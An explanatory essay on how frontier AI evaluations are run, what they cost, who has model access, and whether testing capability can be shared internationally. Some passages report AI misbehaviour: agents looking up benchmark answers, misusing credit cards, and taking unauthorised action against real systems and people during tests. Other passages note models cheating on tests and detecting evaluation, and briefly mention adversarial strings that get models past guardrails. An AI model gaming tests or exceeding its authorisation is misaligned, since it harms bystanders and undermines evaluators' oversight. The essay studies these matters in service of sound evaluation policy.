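# Who Can Test AI Systems: Why the Capability Is Concentrated and Whether It Can Be Shared

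## What it takes to test an AI system, and who does it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. The evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, records its answers or actions, and scores them. Developers run evaluations before they release a model. Governments run them to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Businesses run them, or pay someone else to, before they let customers use a model.

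Much of the testing effort goes into frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, and few organisations outside those companies can examine them properly. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, pointed out that not every country has the money or the specialists to do so.

### Testing as regulatory technology

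The term "regulatory technology", meaning a regulator's means of finding things out, is older than AI regulation. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) traces it to *Inflation and Environmental Concern* (Joskow, 1974), a study of how regulators set the prices of public utilities. Joskow used it for the "organizational structures, standard operating procedures, and legal rules" of that work, and did not include machines. The term came to include software after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments demanded far more reporting and stress testing from banks, the banks bought software to cope, and people in the industry began to speak of "RegTech".

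Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works for the AI developer Anthropic, apply the idea to AI. They count hardware, data-processing systems, complaint procedures, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as regulatory technology. Red-teaming combines the old sense of the term with the new one. It includes procedures, such as choosing the testers and the tests, and machinery, such as a second model that generates strings of apparent gibberish that get the first model past its guardrails when added to a request. Regulatory technology in this wider sense is the methods, software, organisations and procedures that a regulator uses to find out whether a system meets a requirement.

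Some products are simple to test. Hadfield and Clark cite a Canadian rule under which a doll fails if its outer fabric, at an angle of 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Anyone with a flame, a ruler and a stopwatch can check that. China has set similarly specific rules for chatbots. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, and each question bank must hold at least 500 questions. Hadfield and Clark complain that the EU's AI Act and the American risk framework call for developers to assess risks without specifying how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable. Even under the Chinese rules, somebody has to write the questions and decide what counts as a refusal, and a refusal rate doesn't measure whether the model could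 help with a weapon if it stopped refusing.

### One evaluation, from start to finish

*Best Practice* (2026) gives the example of a government institute that wants to know how well a new model answers graduate-level science questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance for third-party evaluators, the organisations that test models they neither built nor deploy.

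The institute first decides why it is testing, for example to compare two models or to judge the risk of misuse, because the purpose affects every later step. Then it defines what it will measure, including which sciences to cover, what "graduate-level" means and what to leave out. It also has to check that the test measures what it is meant to. A multiple-choice exam may measure recall of textbooks when the concern is whether a model can help someone fix a failing experiment. These decisions require knowledge of the field. For weapons and other security matters, only governments have some of that knowledge, which is one reason the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave in 2024 for having state bodies test models. UK AISI is itself a state body and had an interest in making this argument, but the point about secret information is hard to dispute.

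Testers also need test items. Public benchmarks are free, as are two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot, that include many of them. But a benchmark no longer separates strong models once they all score near the top, and a model that saw the questions in training will score higher than it should. Private questions reduce the second problem but require experts' time and some secrecy. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade. Open-ended questions reveal much more about a model but are harder to write and grade, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI*.

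The institute also needs enough questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 50% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on 100 questions, and about three on 1,000. Even with 100 excellent questions, the institute would struggle to tell a model that scores 50% from one that scores 55%.

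The institute needs a harness to put the questions to the model. A harness is software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of harnesses in use, divides the work into stages. The harness loads the reference answers and, if another model will do the marking, sets up that judge. It then calls the system under test, using a single question, a long dialogue or a scaffold, which is code that lets a model work through many steps as an agent. Next, it scores each item, combines the scores and produces a usable report. The work takes software engineers and a working connection to the model.

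A model often performs worse on a first run than it could, because it may refuse or misread the format. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by rewriting prompts over successive runs. The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that elicitation techniques improve performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If that is even roughly right, a low score from an inexperienced team is nearly impossible to interpret, because it could reflect either a weak model or poor elicitation. The Network also warns that evaluators can tune prompts so closely to the test that the score overstates the model's ability. It advises evaluators to mark every model's answers by the same criteria but let the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Elicitation takes skilled labour and computing power, and it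 may require a version of the model that does not refuse.

The full run needs time and more computing power. Evaluators sometimes get very little time, and it has to cover debugging as well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

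Multiple-choice answers are trivial to mark. For open-ended answers, the institute writes a rubric and usually has a language model apply it, so it has to compare the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. This work again requires the experts who wrote the questions.

Then someone must work out what the score means. Whether 60% is alarming depends on how human specialists do on the same questions, and on whether the model failed the rest because it lacked the ability or because the developer had instructed it to decline. The Network's guidance does not cover interpretation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists analysis and reporting as the last of three groups of practices. This step requires both judgement about the field and information that often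 only the developer has.

### Grades of access

An institute can hire people and buy computing power, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it or a law requires the developer to give access.

| Grade of access | What the evaluator gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with its filters and usage limits | Comes too late to affect the release, and filters can hide what the model can do |
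| Pre-release access | Queries to the model before customers have it | Refusals and filters may still hide abilities |
| Safeguards removed | A "helpful-only" version without harmlessness training, or the model with its filters off | The evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs |
| Weights or internal records | The model's inner workings, or training data, source code and the developer's own test results | The greatest risk of leaks |

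In Charnock and colleagues' terms, an evaluator who can test only the released product has no external access before deployment. The second and third rows are both black-box access: the evaluator can question the unreleased model and see its answers, but cannot look inside. Grey-box access adds a partial view inside. For example, an evaluator might see the probability the model gives each possible next word, and use it to estimate how often the model would produce a dangerous answer without asking the same question hundreds of times. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal activations and train the model further without restriction. Such training can bring out abilities that questioning missed.

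Developers have reasons to hesitate over giving outside testers more access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, a helpful-only model would be useful to an attacker, and supervising testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think most of these problems can probably be handled with interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, on-site visits and confidentiality agreements. They draw largely on practice in other industries and concede that some of the privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. Outside access is often black-box only, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says it "remains dependent on developer discretion". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what counts as appropriate.

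Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can examine the models' internal workings from the day of release. The developers may still keep the training data and internal test reports private.

### Who does the testing

Developers' teams have the deepest access and test first. They also decide what counts as a good result, which is Hadfield and Clark's main objection to leaving testing to them.

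UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023. It is part of the science and technology ministry, tests models before and after release, and publishes Inspect. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. CAISI evaluates frontier models in partnership with leading US developers and writes voluntary guidelines. Both institutes had "Safety Institute" in their names until 2025.

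The EU AI Office is the only one of the new institutions with regulatory powers, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG. It enforces the AI Act and can demand information from developers and penalise them, so its access to models has a legal basis, while the British and American bodies rely on agreement. CFG doubted that one office could be both enforcer and research institute. Singapore gave the task to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, with backing from its media and technology regulator. Japan set up a new institute in February 2024 under its information-technology promotion agency to work on how to design and carry out evaluations. Budgets and staff differ widely among these bodies.

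Private evaluators work mostly for developers or by arrangement with them. The best known are two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. Commercial firms also do this work. In 2023, Anthropic had the consultancy Gryphon Scientific examine whether Anthropic's systems could speed up work on biological weapons. The circle of people involved is small. For example, METR came out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on alignment at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US institute.

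The public bodies have been cooperating through the Network since November 2024, when it held its founding meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members are the European Union, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent in Seoul in May 2024, but the last place went to Kenya, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan in which members tested AI agents together.

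The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's press release, presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Two months later, however, NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

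### Sharing tools, results and access

"Sharing" evaluation capability can mean three quite different arrangements.

Countries share tools when they use the same software, test material or written methods but each run their own tests. Inspect is the clearest example, since evaluators anywhere can download it. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it was opening up more of the software behind its evaluations.

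Sharing results means that one body tests a system and others accept the findings. When governments formally agree to do this, it is called mutual recognition. Hadfield and Clark propose it for AI. A government-licensed private regulator would test against a common standard in one jurisdiction, and another jurisdiction would recognise the result. In May 2026, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings, but this is a much weaker arrangement because reading a partner's findings does not commit anyone to act on them.

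Countries share access when evaluators in several of them may examine the same model on comparable terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* provides the nearest example, in which CAISI and UK AISI have both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Only two governments are involved, and the developers consented to the testing.

A ministry could install Inspect and follow the Network's guidance, and still be able to test only public products and open-weight models. Access without staff who know how to elicit a model's abilities could be worse than no access if it produced a reassuring but unreliable score. A country that accepts another's results can do without most of the staff and computing power, but it has to trust tests it may be unable to check. The success of a shared tool is therefore no evidence that governments will accept each other's findings, or that developers will give more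 governments access to their models. The question is whether common standards and public infrastructure can spread the capability to test advanced AI beyond the few countries and firms that now have it, and which of the three kinds of sharing would do so.

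## Theory: why the capability gathers in a few places

Activities that cost a lot to set up but little to repeat tend to be concentrated in a few organizations, and this is partly true of AI testing. Four other mechanisms also concentrate it. People learn to test mainly by testing. Developers give model access to evaluators they already deal with. Security agencies have secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. And an evaluator with access gets better at the work, which gives it a stronger claim to more access. A free tool can lower the set-up cost without changing these four mechanisms.

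### Expensive to build, cheaper to reuse

UK AISI's test "The Last Ones" is an example of what testers spend money on. It is a cyber range, a mock computer network on which a model can practise attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

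Capture-the-flag challenges are simpler security tests. The model has to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server, so marking is trivial. But Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, complained that these challenges usually consist of a few Linux containers that can all connect to one another. A company's network has Windows machines, firewalls, dead ends and intrusion-detection software. To imitate one, his team ran virtual machines on physical servers. Someone also had to write a coherent trail of clues, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network, because programs that generate ranges automatically do this badly. UK AISI brought in a security company, SpecterOps, for much of the work. The company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes the institute thanking it for designing and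 building the ranges.

Once a range exists, testing another model on it takes a connection and computing power. But a range becomes less useful as more models complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, the institute had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first to complete the institute's second range. Once every strong model completes a range, the institute has to pay for a harder one.

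Long tasks are scarce for a similar reason. METR, the non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing a task that long means paying one or more specialists for at least a working day each, and some attempts will fail. The shortage of long tasks makes estimates for strong models imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, adds that even measured times probably overstate what a professional would need, because the people METR times know less about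 the task than someone who does it every day.

Some tests cost almost as much to repeat as to run the first time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The researchers gave 153 people with little experience five tasks in a biosafety laboratory in Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or roughly 22,600 hours of paid time in total. Few people in either group finished the core tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). To test a 2026 model, a team could reuse the protocol and the laboratory but would need to recruit and pay about 150 new beginners.

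### The cost of working separately

In a hypothetical example, ten institutes each want to test 20 models. Building a test suite costs $10 million, running it on one model costs $0.2 million, and adapting someone else's suite costs an institute $1 million.

| Arrangement | Building | Adapting | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every institute works alone | 10 × $10m = $100m | none | 10 × 20 × $0.2m = $40m | $140m |
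| Shared tools | $10m | 10 × $1m = $10m | 10 × 20 × $0.2m = $40m | $60m |
| Shared tools and results | $10m | 10 × $1m = $10m | 20 × $0.2m = $4m | $24m |

In the last row each institute tests two models and accepts the other nine institutes' findings on the remaining 18.

Most of the saving here comes from sharing tools, because building them is the largest expense. If each run costs $2 million, the three totals become $500 million, $420 million and $60 million. Sharing tools then saves only 16%, while sharing results saves 88%. Sharing tools alone therefore saves a smaller share of the total as models become more expensive to test.

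The calculation assumes that all ten institutes can access all 20 models, which is false for unreleased ones. It counts a beginner's run as equal to an expert's. It also assumes that the suite is built only once, although "The Last Ones" needed a successor soon after it was first beaten. It assigns no value to a second opinion.

### What a run costs

Public benchmarks cost much less than the $0.2 million in the example. Many of the published figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that compares AI agents under the same conditions, for which Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives the typical cost of testing one agent, *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices for software-engineering tests, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects costs from many other projects.

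| What the money buys | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight agent benchmarks | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| One pass of SWE-bench Multimodal, with the costliest of three models | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, run once | About $40,000 | Kapoor and Stroebl |
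| The same, run eight times to check reliability | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |

These are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated leaderboard costs from token counts and got figures that differed from the published ones by up to 11.7 times. (A token is a short piece of text, and developers charge by the token.)

Serious security testing costs more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used UK AISI data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. If every run used its full allowance, testing one model would take 17.75 billion tokens. At $15 per million, the price Hugging Face quotes for text sent to Claude Opus 4.1, that would cost about $266,000. A bill of $200,000 is conceivable, but the real one could be far lower, since a run stops when the model succeeds and developers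 discount repeated text.

The token allowance also affects the test result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens. On the institute's narrower security tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete four times in five, from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a tight limit cuts those off first. An institute short of money would therefore underestimate the most capable models, and might not realise it.

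Costs at the frontier are rising as well. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens used by the prices at the time. The cost of running the best model available grew 3- to 18-fold per year. Tokens got cheaper, but the best models used so many more that the total rose. The direction is more reliable than the rate, because the range is wide and each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. Gundlach and colleagues think such costs have pushed independent benchmarking out of universities and towards private firms with capital, which publish only some of what they find.

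### Skill that comes from doing the work

Experienced teams get tests wrong, and they usually find out by running them. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 tasks and altered 53. Some task descriptions had confused people, some scoring functions contained errors, and some tasks let a model score well without doing the work. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of a well-known customer-service benchmark.

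The laboratory trial had the same trouble, at greater expense. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the second day they also had to relax the pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks, because too few people were meeting it. A written guide could have told them to estimate success rates carefully, but they had already tried to do that by consulting experts and running a pilot.

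Some of this knowledge spreads when teams publish their mistakes, so the next trial can start from real success rates. An institute can also rent a ready-made range from SpecterOps or hire people who have done the work, but there aren't many such people. Ghanem says realistic ranges are lacking because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably a good thing.

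### Closeness to developers

Access to a model before release depends mostly on the developer's consent, and evaluators on good terms with the developer get more of it. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, as saying that since access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Testers also often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can make, so they may not have time for a thorough evaluation.

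Chan attributes short deadlines, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to voluntary access. He is convincing about the first two, but the expense has other causes. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range would use just as much computing power if a law guaranteed the evaluator's access.

An evaluator's closeness to the developer affects which tests it builds and how current its findings are. Ghanem said UK AISI chose early on to focus on tests that a computer can mark, partly because it often had little time before a model's release. Anthropic gave UK AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the institute's estimate changed with the second. An evaluator that had seen only the first would have had an outdated estimate within weeks.

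This mechanism may become stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. If he is right, evaluators need access much earlier in development, and developers will probably grant it to fewer of them.

### Knowledge that security agencies hold

Some of the knowledge used in tests for weapons and cyberattacks is secret, and the people who have it may be unable to discuss it with colleagues abroad or with anyone without a clearance.

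The prices of software vulnerabilities give an idea of what the secrets are worth. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI systems, told Axios that a client wanted a harder security benchmark built on serious "zero-days", which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An intelligence agency that already collects zero-days could supply a test with flaws that a private evaluator would struggle to afford. But it would have good reason to refuse, since a flaw loses its value once others know about it.

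This is the hardest mechanism for outsiders to verify, and nobody outside government can say how much better the secret tests are. UK AISI has published advice jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency. This shows that the two are in contact, but it is little evidence of whether secret material goes into the tests. In the biology trial, an advisory board that included national security experts had to authorise publication, which is a different kind of influence because it affects what evaluators may tell others.

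### Access and skill reinforce each other

UK AISI has tested models' security skills since 2023, moving from chat questions to capture-the-flag challenges and then to cyber ranges. It needed strong models to do this, because a team can't discover that its test is too easy until a model passes it, and getting the model months late delays that discovery by months. By 2026 the institute had a range that could distinguish between the best models, which gives developers a reason to want its opinion.

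The first half of this loop, from access to skill, is well supported, but the second half, from skill back to access, is less certain. Britain's government can offer a developer other things besides good testers, and Chan's remark suggests that goodwill counts for at least as much as competence. A developer worried about bad publicity might even prefer a weaker tester. If access depends on goodwill, a country could train excellent evaluators and still be refused.

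### Why the inputs multiply

Suppose we score an institute from 0 to 1 on its tools (*T*), its staff's skill (*S*), its computing power (*C*) and its access to the model in question (*A*). A simple way to describe how much it can learn by testing, *L*, is:

*L* = *T* × *S* × *C* × *A*

An institute with 0.9 for tools, skill and computing power but no access to an unreleased model has *L* = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0. Averaging the four scores would give it 0.68, even though it can't run any tests on that model and can only read the developer's own report, which is open to anyone.

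Multiplying the inputs also means that a free tool helps strong institutes most. If a new shared harness raises everyone's tools score from 0.5 to 0.9, an institute with 0.9 on each of the other three inputs gains 0.29 in capability. An institute with 0.3 on each gains 0.01, about one twenty-seventh as much. Both improve by the same percentage, but the gap between them grows, so sharing one input widely can make the overall capability more unequal.

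The formula is too strict in one respect, because some inputs can partly replace others. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques: more tokens, automatic summaries when a run got long, and repeated attempts. These raised scores considerably on several benchmarks, so an institute can use money to make up for some lack of skill. Neither money nor skill can replace access to an unreleased model. Access to an open-weight model costs nothing beyond the hardware, so the ability to test one depends on the other three inputs.

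### Forces that spread the capability

Free software has already removed some of the work of setting up tests. METR wrote its own harness, Vivaria, in 2023 and later replaced it with Inspect, UK AISI's free one. When METR ran three models on its new tasks in both harnesses, each model got nearly the same time horizon in both. In an earlier comparison on the old tasks, two of five models did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because of how it prompted them. Kapoor and Stroebl say that their shared harness cut evaluations from weeks to hours and eliminated common bugs, so its users also get some of the know-how. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific work, also builds on Inspect and uses its logs to calculate what each agent costs.

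Even cyber ranges are becoming available. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University in China, describes open infrastructure with eight ranges and 156 internal machines, built because researchers lacked open ranges to test on. China is outside the Network, so the capability is spreading here without any agreement between governments. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to develop such technology and think the public sector is unlikely to. Inspect is a fairly good counterexample, although UK AISI needed a contractor for its ranges. One drawback of open material is that people post the solutions online, as Ghanem noticed with public capture-the-flag challenges. Free software also does nothing to reduce secrecy or a developer's reluctance to give outsiders access.

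The falling price of any given level of ability also helps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, an evaluation that costs $100,000 today would cost $10,000 to $20,000 in a year and $1,000 to $4,000 in two, using newer and cheaper models of equal ability. Their estimate for software engineering is uncertain enough to be compatible with no fall at all. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) gives a much wider range of 9 to 900 times a year. It concludes that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year when an ability is new, and that many people can afford the ability itself soon afterwards. A poor institute therefore can't afford the evaluation until about the time when a warning stops being useful.

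Researchers have also found ways to test less. Hugging Face reports that evaluators can cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the factor is only 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* also saves steps by predicting how an agent's attempt will end. These methods suit someone choosing between products, but an institute that wants to know whether a model can carry out a particular attack needs to measure the model's actual level of ability, which a ranking doesn't show.

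AI could weaken more of the mechanisms than cheap software does, because it can do some of the skilled work. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to help inspect their logs and found agents that searched online for the benchmark, and others that misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. UK AISI has used automatic graders to summarise where agents get stuck, which helps when there are thousands of runs to read. McFadyen and colleagues used one model to mark answers and to stop runs in which another model kept submitting the same answer. In these cases people still decided what to measure and whether the test measured it, so the models took over more of the reading and marking than of the judgement.

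AI models may also make secrets less valuable. The systems tested on *AgentCyberRange* found previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular software. When Canal explained the price of zero-days to one AI company, the company replied that its model could find new ones on the open internet. If models can produce test material of that quality, evaluators won't need an intelligence agency to supply it for cybersecurity tests. Biology is different because someone still has to test a model's suggestion about a virus in a laboratory.

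Automated testing also depends on developers, because the best model for building or marking tests is likely to be one of the newest, and a developer can use its own models before anyone outside has them. A model used this way needs checking as well, since Chan warns that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them.

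## Theory: the arguments for and against sharing

Advocates of sharing give four main reasons, and there are at least six reasons to be wary. These arguments support different policies. A good reason to publish test software may not justify letting a foreign government test an unreleased model, and one of the usual arguments for sharing is also a reason not to accept another country's test results.

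### Why share

Many institutes can run the same test suite without wearing it out. But when an institute decides what to build, it counts only the benefit to itself, so countries that decide separately will build fewer suites than would be worth having. Underprovision of this kind is the usual problem with what economists call public goods, which many people can use at once and which are hard to keep from anyone.

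Suppose a test suite costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of ten institutes. Together they would gain $30 million, but no institute would spend $10 million alone to get $3 million. If the suite is worth $12 million to the United Kingdom, however, the United Kingdom will build it anyway and can let the others have it free, which is roughly how Inspect came about. Tests that no rich country needs for itself, such as a test of medical advice in Swahili, still don't get built.

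*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites a broader claim, made in a statement from a 2024 expert meeting in Venice, that AI safety itself is a global public good. That may be true, but a country can't download safety the way it can download test software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the more practical point that some safety work, including risk evaluations, gives little competitive advantage, so rivals can share it, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. The comparison is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because a team that learns to elicit an ability has also learned how to get more out of the model.

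The second argument is that another institute's test of the same model will catch some of the first institute's mistakes, because evaluators who work separately tend to make different ones. If each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the chances are independent, two institutes both miss it 4% of the time and three all miss it 0.8% of the time. But a second tester also nearly doubles the rate of false alarms if each institute wrongly reports a danger 5% of the time and a government acts on any report.

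According to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and none remained when OpenAI released the model. This is good evidence for having one outside tester, but it doesn't show much about the value of a tenth. Disagreements between testers can also be hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that testers may reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks. When two institutes disagree, they have to work out whether one of them made a mistake or they tested for different things.

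Third, tests for local harms need local testers. What counts as harm depends partly on language, law and custom, and a tester who doesn't know these can't write the right questions or recognise a harmful answer. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that systems trained on Western data often fail elsewhere. It defines the Global Majority as the economically and socially marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. It contrasts the EU, which sorts risks by severity, with the African Union, whose 2024 strategy lists environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values.

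A model evaluation can't measure how much water a data centre uses. Misinformation in a local language is easier to test for, usually with the publicly available product. The biology of a virus is the same in Nairobi and London, but a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. The argument therefore supports adaptable tools and local staff much more strongly than it supports pre-release access.

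The fourth argument is about fairness. A model released in one country can harm people in another. Tests can estimate a risk but can't settle how much risk is acceptable, and people should have a say in the risks that others impose on them. So countries that only use frontier models should help set the thresholds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in places that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer, and the thresholds already differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but none of the duties South Korea imposes on models that meet its criteria.

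A government that hosts a developer may answer that its own voters decide what its companies can build. And a seat on a committee lets a country object that a 2% risk is too high, but doesn't give it a way to find out whether the risk is really 20%.

### Why hold back

A test for weapons knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge, and each new holder of the test is another place it can leak from. Wide sharing could therefore increase the danger the test is meant to measure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) counts tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities among the areas where cooperation could expose secrets. It adds that a partner might hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure.

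Running a test can also be dangerous. According to Schwab and colleagues, UK AISI and two developers reported in July 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. UK AISI counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. UK AISI is one of the most experienced institutes, so a beginner with a strong agent and a downloaded harness could easily have more of these accidents.

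The best reply is to publish the software and keep the dangerous test items private. Partial sharing has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols and ways of verifying facts about AI systems may suit cooperation between rivals. For a country with no weapons specialists, though, the reply fails on the gravest risks, because the country would get the software without the test items it needs.

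Published tests also lose value once they leak into training data, which weakens the claim that a suite doesn't wear out with use. Private items also help with this, but only while every holder keeps them private. If each of ten institutes has a 3% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. An institute that tests a model on the developer's servers also has to send its items to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the institute may have no way to check. Writing new items regularly is safer, but it takes experts' time every year.

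A common toolkit has a subtler cost. Institutes that use the same tool inherit the same flaws, and a flaw they all share can't show up as a disagreement between them. So ten tests may provide little more assurance than one. If *c* is the chance that the tool hides an ability from everyone, and *m* is the chance that an institute misses it through its own mistakes, then the chance that all *n* institutes miss it is:

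*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ

With *c* at 10% and *m* at 11%, one institute misses the ability about 20% of the time. Two institutes with the same tool both miss it 11% of the time, and ten all miss it 10% of the time. Two institutes with unrelated tools, each missing the ability 20% of the time, would both miss it only 4% of the time, which is better than ten institutes with the same tool.

One reply is to build several independent versions. METR needed a second harness for comparison before it could see that its own affected some models' scores. Under the earlier cost assumptions, sharing two suites would still cost half as much as working alone. But a good free tool discourages people from paying for an alternative, and METR itself moved to Inspect. Separate versions may also share the same mistakes, because the circle of evaluators is small. If they all adopt the same poor definition of a dangerous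 ability, every version will contain it.

Agreeing on standards now could commit testers to methods they will soon regret, because testing methods change quickly and a standard becomes hard to change once companies and regulators have built on it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the EU AI Act "a snapshot of 2023's best and worst assumptions about AI". Schwab and colleagues found that only five of the 20 binding instruments in their study define general-purpose AI.

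Review dates are the usual way to keep standards up to date. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, proposes agreements made of separate modules and, in a later chapter, recommends building in a way to amend them. A review date guarantees a meeting, but the members still have to agree on a change, and the same chapter concedes that bodies working by consensus are slow. Mythos Preview's success rate on "The Last Ones" doubled in about a month, so even a yearly review could leave a standard well out of date.

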